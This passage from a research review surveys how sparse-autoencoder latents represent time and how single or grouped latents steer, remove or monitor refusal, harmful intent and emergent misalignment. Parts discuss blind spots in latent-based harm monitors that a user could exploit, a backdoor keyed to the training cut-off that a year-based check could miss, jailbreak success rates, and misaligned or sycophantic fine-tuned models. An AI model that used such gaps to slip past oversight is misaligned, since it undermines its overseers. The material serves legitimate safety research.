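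A single latent can't represent the whole week because it has only one decoder vector, and no single direction in this plane is enough. The first coordinate alone can't distinguish Tuesday from Sunday, since both are at 0.62. Tilting the direction by about 13° gives every day its own value, but the days then come in the order Monday, Tuesday, Sunday, Wednesday, Saturday, Thursday, Friday, so moving a fixed distance along that line doesn't correspond to adding a fixed number of days.

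Engels and colleagues found the circles using SAEs. They grouped latents with similar decoder vectors, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time, and looked at the directions in which the result varied most. Some groups produced circles of days or months in the right order, and GPT-2 also had one for the years of the twentieth century. The SAEs therefore captured the circles, but only in groups of latents.

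Engels and colleagues proposed a definition for deciding whether a group represents one multi-dimensional feature or several simpler ones. A feature is reducible if some rotation and shift of its coordinates separates it into parts that are statistically independent or never active together. For example, latitude and longitude might be independent parts of a location, and breeds of dog might be parts that never occur together. A circle of days can't be separated in either way, because knowing one coordinate narrows down the other and both are usually active. Real data rarely meet the definition exactly, so they scored how close each group came. Of 1,000 groups in GPT-2, those for days, months and years ranked 9th, 28th and 15th.

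Engels and colleagues then tested whether models use the circles, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B correctly answered 31 of 49 questions about days and 125 of 144 about months, and Llama 3 8B correctly answered 29 and 143. In the early layers, they moved the activation for the starting day to another day's position on the circle and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with an average. This changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation did. They also tried points inside and outside the circle in Mistral 7B, and the answer depended mainly on the point's angle around the circle.

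This is good evidence that the circle is enough to encode the day in these tasks. It doesn't rule out that the rest of the activation encodes the day too, because the experiment averaged out the rest in case it held a backup. Having a circle also doesn't always mean that a model can use it for arithmetic. GPT-2 has the circles but got only 8 of the 49 questions about days right.

In Mistral 7B, "very early on Monday" lies closer to Sunday on the circle of days of the week, and "very late on Monday" lies closer to Tuesday. This is some evidence against the objection that such circles are only a by-product of compressing ordinary one-dimensional features, because seven unrelated features, one for each day, would not obviously produce this pattern. But the pattern could also arise if phrases such as "very early" slightly activate the feature for the neighbouring day, so it does not rule out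 the objection.

Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, come closest to directly counting the latents that one of these concepts uses. They selected 77 latents that respond to month names in an SAE on layer 8 of Mistral 7B. The 12 that contribute most to the representation of months account for only 28% of the 77 latents' total activation on month names.

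Their theory helps to explain why a circle can take so many latents. Suppose an SAE may use only one latent at a time to rebuild a point on a continuous circle. To keep the error below 10% of the radius everywhere, it needs 32 latents with evenly spaced decoder vectors, and to keep it below 5% it needs 63. More generally, if a feature has d dimensions and the SAE may use at most k latents for it, with k smaller than d, the number of latents needed grows at least in proportion to

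(t/ε)^((d − k)/k)

where t is the feature's size and ε is the permitted error. Once k reaches d, this pressure disappears, because d well-chosen directions are enough (if latents may take negative values, as the theorem allows).

There are only twelve months, though, so twelve latents could represent them without error. The count of 77 must partly reflect something else, such as the different contexts in which month names occur. Dalili and Mahdavi selected the latents by their responses and did not ablate or amplify them one by one, so the count measures detection and gives little evidence about control. They also trained an alternative type of SAE whose units are small groups of directions. Eight of its groups responded to month names. Two of these accounted for 67% of the eight groups' activity on month names, and one of the two contained the full circle.

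A date latent can be narrower than its label suggests. *Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models* (2025) describes a latent labelled "date expressions" that, according to the accompanying explanation, responds specifically to the day of the month, as in "January 1". It would therefore miss "March 2003", which most people would also call a date expression.

### The current year and the training cut-off

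Besides representing calendar years, a model needs some estimate of the current year. *The Other Mind* (2025) found that early layers represent years mainly as numbers, and deeper layers represent them relative to a reference year. The second representation largely replaces the first in the Qwen models, but both remain in the Llama models.

van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, measured the model's sense of the present in two ways. One was to ask for the current year. The other was to give the model "In 1960 there", "In 2030 there" and so on, and find the first year for which it preferred "is", "are" or "will" to "was" or "were". Across 13 models without post-training, the year at which the tense switched was on average 0.85 years from the end of the training data.

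In OLMo2-7B, a single direction was enough to control the switch between tenses. Van Adrichem and colleagues took the activation at the last token of a year and replaced only its component along that direction with the component from a prompt about a different year. When they did this in layers 4 to 22, the verb changed tense to match the new year. Swaps along random directions did not have this effect. In early layers, the swap also worked with four-digit numbers that were not years, so the direction partly represents numbers that look like years.

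This is evidence for a simple representation of whether a year is past or future. It is compatible with the more complicated shapes that other studies found in representations of years, because choosing between "was" and "will" requires much less information than identifying the year.

The year a model gives when asked does not depend on the same mechanism as its choice of tense. Models acquire a stable answer only in post-training, and van Adrichem and colleagues found no consistent pathway behind it. Naming a different year in the prompt changed the stated year in 94.6% of cases, but changed the year at which the tense switched in only 1.7%. Editing the model's weights could change either year, but an edit made for one did not carry over to the other.

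If a developer tests a model by telling it that the year is 2019, the model could answer "2019" while its choice of tense still reflects its training data. A monitor based on the stated year could miss a backdoor that depends on the representation behind the model's choice of tense. Nobody seems to have checked which of the two representations the backdoored models of Price and colleagues relied on.

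### Planning horizon along one direction

The planning horizon is the best candidate so far for a temporal concept with a simple representation. Gupta and Shenk (2026), in *Time in the Residual Stream*, studied it in seven models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. They wrote sentences about waiting for an event and changed only the phrase for when it would happen, in ten steps from "tomorrow" to "in five hundred years". They averaged the activations for each step and measured how far each average lay along the direction of a probe that distinguishes short from long horizons.

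The position along this direction was close to

position = a log(days) + b

with a and b fitted separately for each layer. On this scale, the step from one day to ten days is as large as the step from ten years to a hundred. The average R², the share of the variation that the formula explains, was between 0.905 and 0.954 depending on the model.

The evidence for a logarithm in particular is weaker than these figures suggest. Gupta and Shenk compared it with a formula that uses only the rank of each step, from 1 to 10. The logarithm fitted better in 97% of cases, but its average advantage in every model was inconclusive by their own threshold. A small advantage is expected, because they spaced the ten steps so that rank and the logarithm of the number of days have a correlation of about 0.995. A formula with a bend fitted clearly better than either, which they attribute to the longest horizons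 being squeezed together.

A good fit along one direction also doesn't rule out variation in other directions. Gupta and Shenk drew a smooth curve through the ten averages and divided its length by the straight-line distance between its ends, so a straight line would have a ratio of 1. Their main text describes the ratio as falling towards 1 in the middle layers, but a table in the appendix gives averages of 3.3 to 4.8 for those layers, which would mean a strongly curved path. Some of the curvature could come from the wording, since each horizon always had the same phrase.

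They also compared steering along a straight line with steering along the curve, in each of the seven models with two kinds of prompt. In nine of the 14 cases, the resulting states looked practically equally natural. The curve was better in three cases, most clearly in Gemma 2 2B, and the straight line was very slightly better in two. So straight-line steering usually seems to sacrifice little naturalness. But they judged naturalness from a probe on the final layer and did not check what the models wrote.

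Other experiments in the same paper distinguish where the horizon can be detected from what affects the model's output. The ten attention heads (the parts of the model that move information between tokens) whose outputs best revealed the horizon were almost never among the ten whose replacement had the largest effect. In Llama 3.1 8B, transferring the whole activation changed the output, but transferring only its component along the difference between the average long-horizon and short-horizon activations had almost no effect. Gupta and Shenk can't tell whether Llama represents the horizon differently or whether that run was faulty.

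Mráz and Shenk changed how often Qwen3-32B chose long-term over short-term answers by altering its activations. They took 400 questions, each with a short-term and a long-term answer, and subtracted the average activation for the short-term answers from the average for the long-term ones. Adding this difference at layer 44 raised the share of long-term choices on new questions from 77% to 93%, and subtracting it lowered the share to 34%. Random directions of the same length changed the share by at most 5.6 points at any layer.

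The direction also affected choices about money, which had played no part in finding it. The model had to recommend either a sum now or a larger sum later, with delays from one hour to ten years. Averaged over the delays, the later sum had to be this large before the model preferred it to $100 now:

| Steering at layer 40 | Later sum needed |
| --- | --- |
| Strongly towards the short term | $834 |
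| None | $267 |
| Strongly towards the long term | $112 |

For a ten-year delay, the sums needed under the two kinds of steering differed by a factor of more than 56. Moderate steering towards the long term also improved the model's travel plans somewhat, but very strong steering made them worse. The strongest steering added a vector more than a third as long as the activation itself, so it may well have changed other things too.

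This shows that one direction can control time preferences, but the direction may encode more than planning horizon. Mráz and Shenk point out that the long-term answers were often more abstract and strategic, and the short-term ones more urgent and reactive. In one pair of answers about a system failure, the short-term answer is to contain the damage and the long-term answer is to redesign the architecture. As a classifier, the direction was 96% accurate on questions that mentioned time explicitly but only 77% accurate on questions that did not, such as the one about the system failure.

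### No direct test of horizon latents

Both horizon studies use dense directions, so neither shows that one latent is enough to represent horizon. An SAE might represent Mráz and Shenk's direction with separate latents for distant dates, prevention and strategy. Even if horizon is a single graded quantity, splitting, absorption or a separate latent for each end of the scale could still spread it over several latents.

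Nobody seems to have published an experiment in which they looked for the planning horizon or the training cut-off in several SAE latents and then changed those latents separately and together. (*Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) concerns the order of tokens in a text, not the concept of time.) The evidence on time consists of interventions on tense latents in two models and a count of month latents in one. It is thinner than the evidence on refusal, where several teams have intervened on latents in different models.

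The missing experiment would not be hard to run, because Qwen-Scope already provides SAEs for Qwen3-8B, one of the seven models that Gupta and Shenk studied. Researchers could use the method that Kissane and colleagues applied to refusal to see how many latents are needed to reconstruct the horizon direction. They could then steer with the best latent alone and with all of those latents together, and compare the effects on prompts that never mention time.

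## What happens when a single latent is amplified, removed or monitored

If a concept is spread over several latents, turning one of them up can cause a behaviour that turning the same latent off does not stop. Suppose a concept corresponds to the vector

v = 0.6d₁ + 0.5d₂ + 0.4d₃

where d₁, d₂ and d₃ are decoder vectors of length 1 at right angles to each other. When the concept is present, the three latents take the values 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4. The model shows the behaviour that goes with the concept whenever the activation's projection on the direction of v is above 0.4. If the latents have values z₁, z₂ and z₃, this projection is

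(0.6z₁ + 0.5z₂ + 0.4z₃) / √0.77

where √0.77, or about 0.88, is the length of v. Setting latents to zero has the following effects:

| Latents removed | Projection | Behaviour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.88 | Yes |
| First | 0.47 | Yes |
| Second | 0.59 | Yes |
| Third | 0.70 | Yes |
| Second and third | 0.41 | Yes |
| First and second | 0.18 | No |

Someone who removed the latents one at a time and watched only the behaviour would conclude that none of them mattered. Amplifying the first latent would suggest that it does matter, because setting it to its usual value of 0.6 on an input without the concept raises the projection from 0 to 0.41, just enough to trigger the behaviour.

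An experimenter using the first latent alone would have to set it to 1.28, more than twice its usual value, to reach the usual projection of 0.88. This would also move the activation by 0.94 at right angles to v, further than it moves along v, and would change anything else the model computes from those directions.

### Amplifying a refusal latent

O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to make Phi-3 Mini safer by amplifying one latent. They trained a TopK SAE with 24,576 latents on the model's sixth layer. To choose the latent, they started with a single refusal, the model's reply to a request for a manual on making Molotov cocktails. Fewer than 100 latents were active on at least two of its tokens. They clamped these candidates at 12, tested them on 250 prompts, and found five that affected refusal. They used the one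 with the strongest and most consistent effect, latent 22373, in their main experiments.

They compared two clamping values with a system prompt that told the model to consider safety before answering:

| | No change | System prompt | Latent at 10 | Latent at 12 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unsafe prompts refused | 58.3% | 69.5% | 90.7% | 96.0% |
| Harmless prompts refused | 6.0% | 18.1% | 40.6% | 68.4% |
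| Success of multi-turn jailbreaks | 55.9% | 29.4% | 42.7% | 32.6% |
| Accuracy on MMLU (exam questions) | 68.8% | 68.0% | 58.6% | 36.0% |
| Accuracy on GSM8K (school mathematics) | 82.5% | 83.5% | 70.0% | 35.6% |

The latent clearly affects refusal, well beyond the one request used to select it. But raising the clamp from 10 to 12 made the model refuse only about 5 percentage points more of the unsafe prompts and 28 points more of the harmless ones. The system prompt was less effective than clamping on single unsafe prompts but reduced multi-turn jailbreaks more, with almost no loss of accuracy.

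The steered model scored lower on benchmarks because it gave more wrong answers, and on MMLU it developed a strong preference for option C. O'Brien and colleagues found no case in which it refused a benchmark question, so over-refusal does not explain the lower scores. Accuracy also fell when they repeated the experiment with a latent for Western philosophy, in some cases by more. The damage therefore seems to come from forcing a latent to a high value, rather than from anything specific to refusal.

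The opening example suggests one reason why amplifying a single latent does damage. If latent 22373 carries only part of refusal, it has to be unusually active to have the effect of the whole, and this adds a lot that is unrelated to refusal. The main experiments can't confirm this because they amplify one latent and don't test whether a smaller increase spread over all five would do less damage.

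Llama 3.1 8B showed a similar trade-off. Clamping a refusal latent at 2.5 raised refusals of unsafe prompts from 60% to 80%, but it also raised refusals of harmless prompts from 3% to 12% and lowered accuracy on GSM8K from 79% to 61%. O'Brien and colleagues suggest steering only when a separate classifier is unsure whether a prompt is safe. Most harmless prompts would then not be steered, but safety would depend heavily on the classifier.

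*Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses the same approach to pick one refusal latent for each of two Qwen3 models, starting from a refused request about hacking. The search considers only tokens in the model's reply, so it too may favour latents for the wording of a refusal.

### Choosing latents by their effect

Refusal might be unusually difficult to steer. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested a much wider range of concepts, with 500 for each of two layers in Gemma 2 2B and 9B. The concepts came from the labels of Gemma Scope latents, so every concept had a latent labelled with it.

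The detection score was how often a text with the concept ranked above one without it. For steering, a language model gave each reply three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The overall steering score was the harmonic mean of the three, so a reply rated 0 on any one scored zero overall.

| Method | Detection (0–1) | Steering (0–2) |
| --- | --- | --- |
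| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Latent named after the concept | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Latent that best detects the concept | 0.917 | 0.157 |

For the last row, Wu and colleagues used labelled examples to find the latent that best detected each concept. This greatly improved detection but made steering slightly worse, so good detection is weak evidence that a latent will steer well. The detection score is also less impressive than it looks, because a classifier that only counted words reached 0.914.

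Kazei found a latent that controls the opening word of a refusal, but it ranked only fourth at separating refusals from wrong answers. The best was a latent for hedges about the present moment.

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that poor labels explain part of the SAEs' low scores. Arad and colleagues argue that a bigger problem is choosing latents by the texts that activate them. They propose selecting latents by their output scores instead, which takes only one run of the model per latent, and discarding those with low scores. On the AxBench concepts for Gemma 2 9B, this gave the following steering scores:

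| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Latents, measured by Wu and colleagues | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Latents, measured again by Arad and colleagues | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Latents with an output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| Difference in means | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |

The nearly threefold gain that Arad and colleagues describe is relative to the scores from Wu and colleagues. Relative to Arad and colleagues' own unfiltered scores, the gain is 1.9-fold at layer 20 and 1.2-fold at layer 31. They suggest that their unfiltered scores were higher than Wu and colleagues' because they sampled different instructions or because the language model that rates the replies is inconsistent.

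The filtered scores are also averages over only the latents that passed, while the other methods had to steer towards every concept. The result shows that some latents steer well and that a test that takes little compute can find them. This is less useful to a safety team that has already chosen its concept, because if the refusal latent fails the test, the team can't use a good latent for an unrelated concept, such as hair, instead. The output score also measures whether a latent promotes certain words, and a behaviour such as refusal involves more than a set of words.

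### Predicting how a latent will steer

Two studies from 2026 examined whether a latent's behavior can be predicted in advance. One of them, *Look Before You Steer* (Khan, Channawar and colleagues, 2026), measured how strongly a latent had to be amplified to raise a model's refusal rate by 10 percentage points. Latents whose decoder vectors pointed in similar directions to many others usually needed less amplification. The rank correlation between this crowding and the required strength was −0.55 in one layer of Gemma 2 9B, but weaker in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. In Qwen3-8B the correlation was positive, but it disappeared among the latents that reached the 10-point threshold.

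Khan and colleagues attribute the main pattern to overlap between decoder vectors. If two vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.5, adding one to the activation also moves it half as far along the other. In Gemma 2 9B, the neighbours of easily steered latents were about 3.4 times as closely aligned with an average refusal direction as those of the other latents. Amplifying one latent may therefore work best when it also moves the activation along several related ones.

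Their results also show that latents can easily pass a test of control. In layer 20, 88 of 100 latents in Gemma 2 2B and 73 of 75 in Gemma 2 9B could raise the refusal rate by 10 points. In Llama, all 300 could. These are not typical latents, because the researchers had selected ones that were more active on harmful prompts and had some effect on the output. But if hundreds of latents in one dictionary can increase refusals, this effect is weak evidence that any particular latent represents refusal. The researchers did not steer with random latents as a control, so it is unclear how much any push of the same size would have increased refusals.

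Khan and colleagues left side effects to future work. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, measured them for 300 latents in each of four models. Duan added each latent's decoder vector to the activation at the end of many different texts and recorded the change Δᵢ in the model's scores for the next word. The stability of a latent is the average over texts of

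|cos(Δᵢ, Δ̄)|

where Δ̄ is the average change. A stability of 1 means that the changes all lie along one line. Duan also counted how many latents in a later layer changed noticeably, relative to the size of the effect on the model's predictions.

Duan predicted both stability and side effects from information available before steering, such as how crowded the decoder vectors are and how often latents are active together. On new texts, latents predicted to steer cleanly did better on both measures in GPT-2 small. They were reliably better only on stability in Pythia-70M, and only on side effects in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. In Llama, they changed about a quarter fewer latents per unit of effect than those predicted to steer badly (0.209 compared with 0.281).

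Screening did not make steering consistent in the two larger models. Even the latents predicted to be clean had an average stability of only 0.17 in Gemma and 0.22 in Llama, so steering the same latent by the same amount changed the model's predictions in very different ways depending on the text. These figures come from encyclopedia text and a single steering strength, so they may not apply to refusal.

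Together, the two studies suggest that the latents that are easiest to steer may not have the fewest side effects. In GPT-2 small, more crowded latents disturbed more of the other latents, with a rank correlation of 0.47. However, nobody seems to have measured both ease of steering and side effects on the same refusal latents, and in Llama a property other than crowding best predicted side effects.

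*When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) reproduced the basic results of *Scaling Monosemanticity* with public SAEs on Llama 3.1 8B, but found steering unpredictable. Amplifying a coffee latent with a coefficient of 2 changed the model's answer about its favourite drink from a margarita to coffee, while other latents needed coefficients of 5, 10 or 15. Steering worked best in the middle layers. In early layers it tended to produce chaotic text, and in late layers it had little effect.

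This seems to conflict with Arad and colleagues, who found the highest output scores in the last third of the model. The strength of amplification may explain the difference. Khan and colleagues found that 46 of 100 latents in a late layer of Gemma 2 9B did not reach their threshold at any strength tested, compared with 2 of 75 in a middle layer. A late latent can therefore clearly affect particular words and still need very strong amplification to change behaviour.

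Ronge and colleagues rely on selected examples, so they cannot say how common the failures are. They argue that a few easily found failures are enough to cause concern in safety-critical uses. This is a fair objection to relying on an untested latent, but it does not show that well-tested latents are unreliable.

### What remains after removal

Experimenters who remove latents usually leave the reconstruction error in place, so any part of the concept in that error remains no matter how many latents they remove.

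In the opening example, suppose the error adds another 0.25 to the projection. Removing the first two latents then leaves 0.43 instead of 0.18, and the behaviour continues. Removing all three leaves 0.25, which is below the threshold, but the SAE would show no sign of the concept even though the activation still contains some of it.

Later layers could also restore what the intervention removed. If the first two latents are removed and there is no reconstruction error, a later layer that adds 0.3 along v would raise the projection from 0.18 to 0.48. It is uncertain whether later layers restore refusal in this way, but checking that the removed latents are still at zero would not reveal it.

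*SAE Interventions are Unreliable* (2026) found that behaviour can return while the targeted latents stay close to the values set by the intervention, and traced this mainly to the reconstruction error. A developer therefore has to test the model's behaviour after an intervention, preferably on inputs other than those used to choose the latent.

Suppressing a latent can also remove a word without removing the idea. One latent that Ronge and colleagues examined had the automatic label "references to coffee", but it responded to the letters "coff" and so also fired on "coffin". When they gave the model the start of a sentence about people lowering something at a funeral, it wrote about a coffin without steering and about a casket with the latent strongly suppressed. If a safety team suppressed a latent for a dangerous topic, the model could stop using the usual terms but continue to discuss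 the topic in other words.

When removing a latent has no visible effect, the model may not use that latent, or other latents and the reconstruction error may carry enough of the concept without it. A graded measurement can help distinguish these cases. In the example, removing the first latent leaves the behaviour unchanged but lowers the projection by 47%. In a real model, the probability of refusing might drop similarly even if the model still refuses every request.

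### Monitoring harmful intent

A monitor only has to detect a concept, so it can work even if its latent has no influence on the model's behaviour. But the latent has to fire on nearly all cases of the concept, and absorption makes this difficult. In the earlier example, a general feature was present on 25% of inputs, and the general latent was silent on the 5% of inputs that also contained a more specific feature. As a detector, this latent would raise no false alarms but have a recall of only 80%. If ten specific latents each absorbed a different 5% of the concept's cases, recall would fall to 50%.

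The monitor would miss every request on the absorbed topics, so a user who found one gap could probably exploit it repeatedly. Lowering the alarm threshold would not help, because a fully absorbed latent is zero on those requests.

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a comparison of SAE-based and dense probes for harmful intent. They trained the probes on about 4,000 prompts to Gemma 2 9B, some with jailbreaks, and tested them on 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with jailbreaks not used in training. Some prompts quoted a harmful request but asked for something innocuous, such as the number of words in it. A prompt with harmful intent counted as harmful even if a jailbreak stopped the model from refusing it.

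A dense probe on the full activations was almost perfect on both familiar and new data. A probe on the best single latent was much worse and could not fit the training data. A probe on about 20 latents fit the training data and did well on similar prompts, but it was clearly worse than the dense probe on new data. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap, although the best single latent then came close to the dense probe in some cases.

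Splitting the concept over several latents can only partly explain why one latent was not enough. Smith and colleagues also trained a dense probe on the SAE's reconstruction, which combines the contributions of all active latents. This probe was also significantly worse on new data than one trained on the original activations. Some of the useful information therefore seems to have been in the reconstruction error, where no choice of latents could recover it.

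Smith and colleagues offer two main explanations. The model may have no basic concept of harmful intent, in which case the dense probe combines many simpler concepts and the SAE is working as intended. Or the model may have the concept, but the SAE failed to learn it. Partly because of these results, the team gave basic SAE research a lower priority.

In the discussion of the post, Marks objected that the experiment was not a good test of whether SAEs break activations down correctly, because even a perfect SAE might not give probes that generalise better than dense ones. Marks would prefer a test in which people use their understanding of the latents to decide which ones a probe may use. A member of the DeepMind team replied that slightly worse performance would have been acceptable, but a large gap suggests that the SAEs did not find the right concepts.

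Another commenter pointed out that the model's own concept of harm may differ slightly from the one in the benchmarks. A latent could represent the model's version well and still do badly on the researchers' labels. The commenter suggested testing whether latents can predict what the model will do, such as whether it will refuse.

These objections are good reasons not to dismiss SAEs as a way to understand models, but much weaker reasons to use a single latent as a monitor. A company that wants to catch harmful requests needs a monitor that matches its own definition of harm, and if it has labelled examples, the dense probe is cheaper and more accurate. Marks sees more promise for interpretability where nobody can collect examples that isolate the concept. A latent may be the best detector available in that situation, but its recall is also hard to measure.

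The SAEs did help in one respect, by revealing that harmful and harmless prompts in the original data differed in formatting, for instance in whether they ended in brackets. The team removed these differences before training the probes. The dense probe might otherwise have learned to rely on them, so the comparison slightly favours the dense probe.

In AxBench, by contrast, the best single latent detected concepts almost as well as the difference in means (0.917 compared with 0.942). This is probably largely because Wu and colleagues took their concepts from the labels of existing latents, which made it likely that at least one latent would suit each concept, whereas people chose harmful intent as a concept because they needed it.

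### The "toxic persona" latent

Single latents look much better in OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). Emergent misalignment happens when fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, makes it behave badly on unrelated questions as well. The researchers looked for latents that could push the original model towards misalignment without any such fine-tuning, and found that latent 10 was the most effective.

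They then examined what the latent represents. It activated most strongly on training documents that quote morally questionable characters. Among jailbreak prompts, it responded most to those that try to make the model play a different character. The researchers also read what the model wrote when they amplified the latent. They concluded that it represents toxic and harmful speech and behaviour, and a character with consistent traits rather than any one trait. They therefore named it the "toxic persona" latent.

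This is a stronger case than most because the texts that activate the latent fit its effect on the model, which is how the researchers found it. A single latent may also represent a character better than it represents refusal, because playing one role can lead to many kinds of bad behaviour.

But the most effective latent may be one of several that can produce a behaviour. In the opening example, the first latent was the most effective of the three, and amplifying it to its usual value was enough to trigger the behaviour, yet removing it changed nothing visible. A better test of whether a latent accounts for all of a behaviour is to suppress it in a model that is already misaligned. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) amplifies candidate latents in aligned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B and suppresses them in misaligned versions.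 It looks for steering strengths that leave at most 10% of the replies incoherent.

Steering can stop a behaviour even when the steered latent carries only part of the concept, because pushing the latent below zero can offset what other latents contribute. In the opening example, setting the first latent to zero leaves a projection of 0.47, and the behaviour continues. Setting it to −0.2 lowers the projection to 0.33 and stops the behaviour, although the other two latents are as active as before. An experimenter testing whether one latent carries the whole concept therefore has to set it to zero and no lower.

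## Choosing and testing groups of latents

When one latent represents only part of a concept, researchers have to work with a group. They score each latent and keep the top k, because there are too many combinations to try them all. A dictionary of 16,384 latents contains 134 million pairs alone. The choice of score strongly affects how many latents seem necessary to represent a concept.

### Similarity, activation difference and attribution

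One common score is the cosine similarity between a latent's decoder vector and a dense direction, such as the refusal direction. It takes very little computation, but a latent can point along the refusal direction and never activate on a harmful request. The score can also miss latents that matter, such as the "short" latent in the first-letter experiment, which had only a small cosine similarity with the probe.

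Another score, which Kissane and colleagues used for refusal, is Δzᵢ, the difference in a latent's average value between two datasets. If the decoder vectors all had length 1 and were at right angles, and the SAE made no errors, Δzᵢ would give the same ranking as cosine similarity, because the refusal direction's component along each dᵢ would be Δzᵢ. Decoder vectors in real dictionaries overlap, so the rankings differ. Neither score measures whether a latent affects what the model writes.

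Attribution does estimate this. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, used it at OpenAI to find latents that contribute to misaligned replies. They sampled a misaligned model repeatedly on the same prompts to get pairs of replies, one with the unwanted behaviour and one without. For a given reply, let L be the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to it. Let aₜ be the activation at prompt token t, ā the average activation over many prompts, and gₜ the gradient of L with respect to aₜ. The attribution of latent i at that token is

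δᵢₜ = −(gₜ · dᵢ)((aₜ − ā) · dᵢ)

The first bracket measures how quickly L changes along the latent's decoder vector, and the second measures how far the activation lies beyond the average in that direction. Their product estimates how much L would rise if the activation's component along dᵢ returned to its average. A single gradient gives this estimate for every latent, whereas measuring the rise directly would take a separate model run for each one, and OpenAI's team typically uses a dictionary of two million latents.

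The team averaged the attribution over the prompt's tokens, subtracted the value for the good reply from the value for the bad one, and averaged the result over all pairs. The subtraction removes what the two replies share. It can also correct an error in the estimate, which assumes that the gradient stays roughly constant as the activation changes.

In the earlier toy model, suppose latent A adds 6 to a refusal score that starts at −3, so that the model refuses 95% of the time, and that A adds nothing on average text. Removing A would raise L for the refusal by 3.0, but its attribution is only 0.28, because small changes in the score barely affect L when the model is already so likely to refuse. For the reply that complies, the attribution is −5.72. The difference between the two attributions is 6, exactly what A adds to the score. Real models have more than two possible replies and many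 more non-linear steps, so the difference will be a less exact correction.

Dupre la Tour and Mossing tested the method on a model fine-tuned to give inaccurate health information, using 35 pairs of replies, and on a model that sometimes wrongly endorsed users' beliefs, using 148 pairs. For each model, they steered with the 100 latents that had the largest difference in attribution, one at a time. For comparison, they did the same with the 100 latents whose activations differed most between the misaligned model and a separate, aligned one. More of the latents chosen by attribution could steer the models towards or away from the behaviour, and their average effect was larger.

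The same latent had the highest attribution in both cases and the strongest steering effect, increasing misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%. Dupre la Tour and Mossing call it the "provocative" latent because it fires on heated political argument and amplifying it makes the model write incendiary text. Since it drives two such different behaviours, it is hardly the model's concept of either. Many other latents in the top 100 also had an effect, but the team steered with only one at a time, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the behaviour the group accounts for.

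Attribution can also miscount latents, because the formula uses the activation's component along dᵢ, not the latent's own value. An inactive latent can therefore score highly if other latents or the reconstruction error contribute to that component.

### Suppressing some latents and amplifying others

In *REINS*, Ding, Xu and colleagues (2026) amplify refusal latents and suppress the latents that support a harmful answer. They argue that amplifying refusal latents alone is often too weak because the other group is still active.

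The group to suppress is different for every prompt. REINS first lets the model begin its unsteered answer and reads at most 32 tokens of it. It then uses a form of attribution to find the latents that most support this beginning. On Qwen3.5-4B-Base it sets the top 12 to zero at every token of the new answer. The latents to amplify are always the same. Ding and colleagues scored each latent by

μ(refusals) − max(μ(neutral answers), μ(unsteered answers to harmful prompts))

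where μ is the latent's average value on each kind of text. The maximum excludes latents that are active in any answer from an assistant, as well as those that are already active in harmful answers. Two latents were enough, and REINS adds to their values over the first eight tokens.

Ding and colleagues tested this on harmful requests disguised as ordinary tasks. They also built an optional gate, which applies the steering only if a prompt looks harmful:

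| | No steering | REINS | REINS with gate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful answers to disguised requests | 90.3% | 26.3% | 26.7% |
| Explicit refusals of disguised requests | 3.7% | 63.7% | 62.7% |
| Refusals of similar but harmless requests | 3.7% | 22.3% | 4.7% |
| MT-Bench (quality of conversation, out of 10) | 7.25 | 3.15 | 7.22 |

Suppressing one group alone reduced harmful answers, but many of the new answers avoided the request without refusing it. Amplifying the other group alone produced more refusals but still left many harmful answers. These results fit the evidence from Zhao and colleagues and from Yeo and colleagues that refusal has several parts.

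REINS changes fourteen latents per prompt, and the twelve it suppresses vary a lot between prompts. The 25 frequently selected latents that Ding and colleagues examined made up only about 38% of 7,200 selections. The gate compares the average latent values on a prompt with a pattern of 256 latents, so recognising a harmful request took many more latents than changing the answer to it. The gate opened for 99.3% of the harmful test prompts, but Ding and colleagues calibrated it on prompts from the same benchmark, and it may do worse on harmful requests disguised in other ways.

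The results were weaker on smaller models. On Qwen3.5-2B-Base, with eight latents in each group, harmful answers fell from 88.7% to 24.8%, but 12.8% of the answers were unusable. On the chat model Gemma 3 1B, harmful answers fell only from 82.0% to 51.7%. Ding and colleagues compared REINS only with other methods that use SAEs, so a dense direction might have done as well.

### Latents that complement each other

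Choosing the top-ranked latents can fill a group with near copies of the same latent. Morise (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, avoids this by choosing latents one at a time and accounting for those already in the group.

The method describes a dataset by how often each latent fires on it. If latent i fires with probability pᵢ on dataset A and qᵢ on dataset B, it contributes

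jᵢ = H((pᵢ + qᵢ)/2) − ½H(pᵢ) − ½H(qᵢ)

to the distance between the datasets, where H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p). This is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, or the average information that one look at the latent gives about which dataset a text comes from. With logarithms to base 2, a latent that fires on 10% of A and 50% of B contributes 0.15 bits, one that fires on 10% and 90% contributes 0.53, and one that fires equally often on both contributes nothing.

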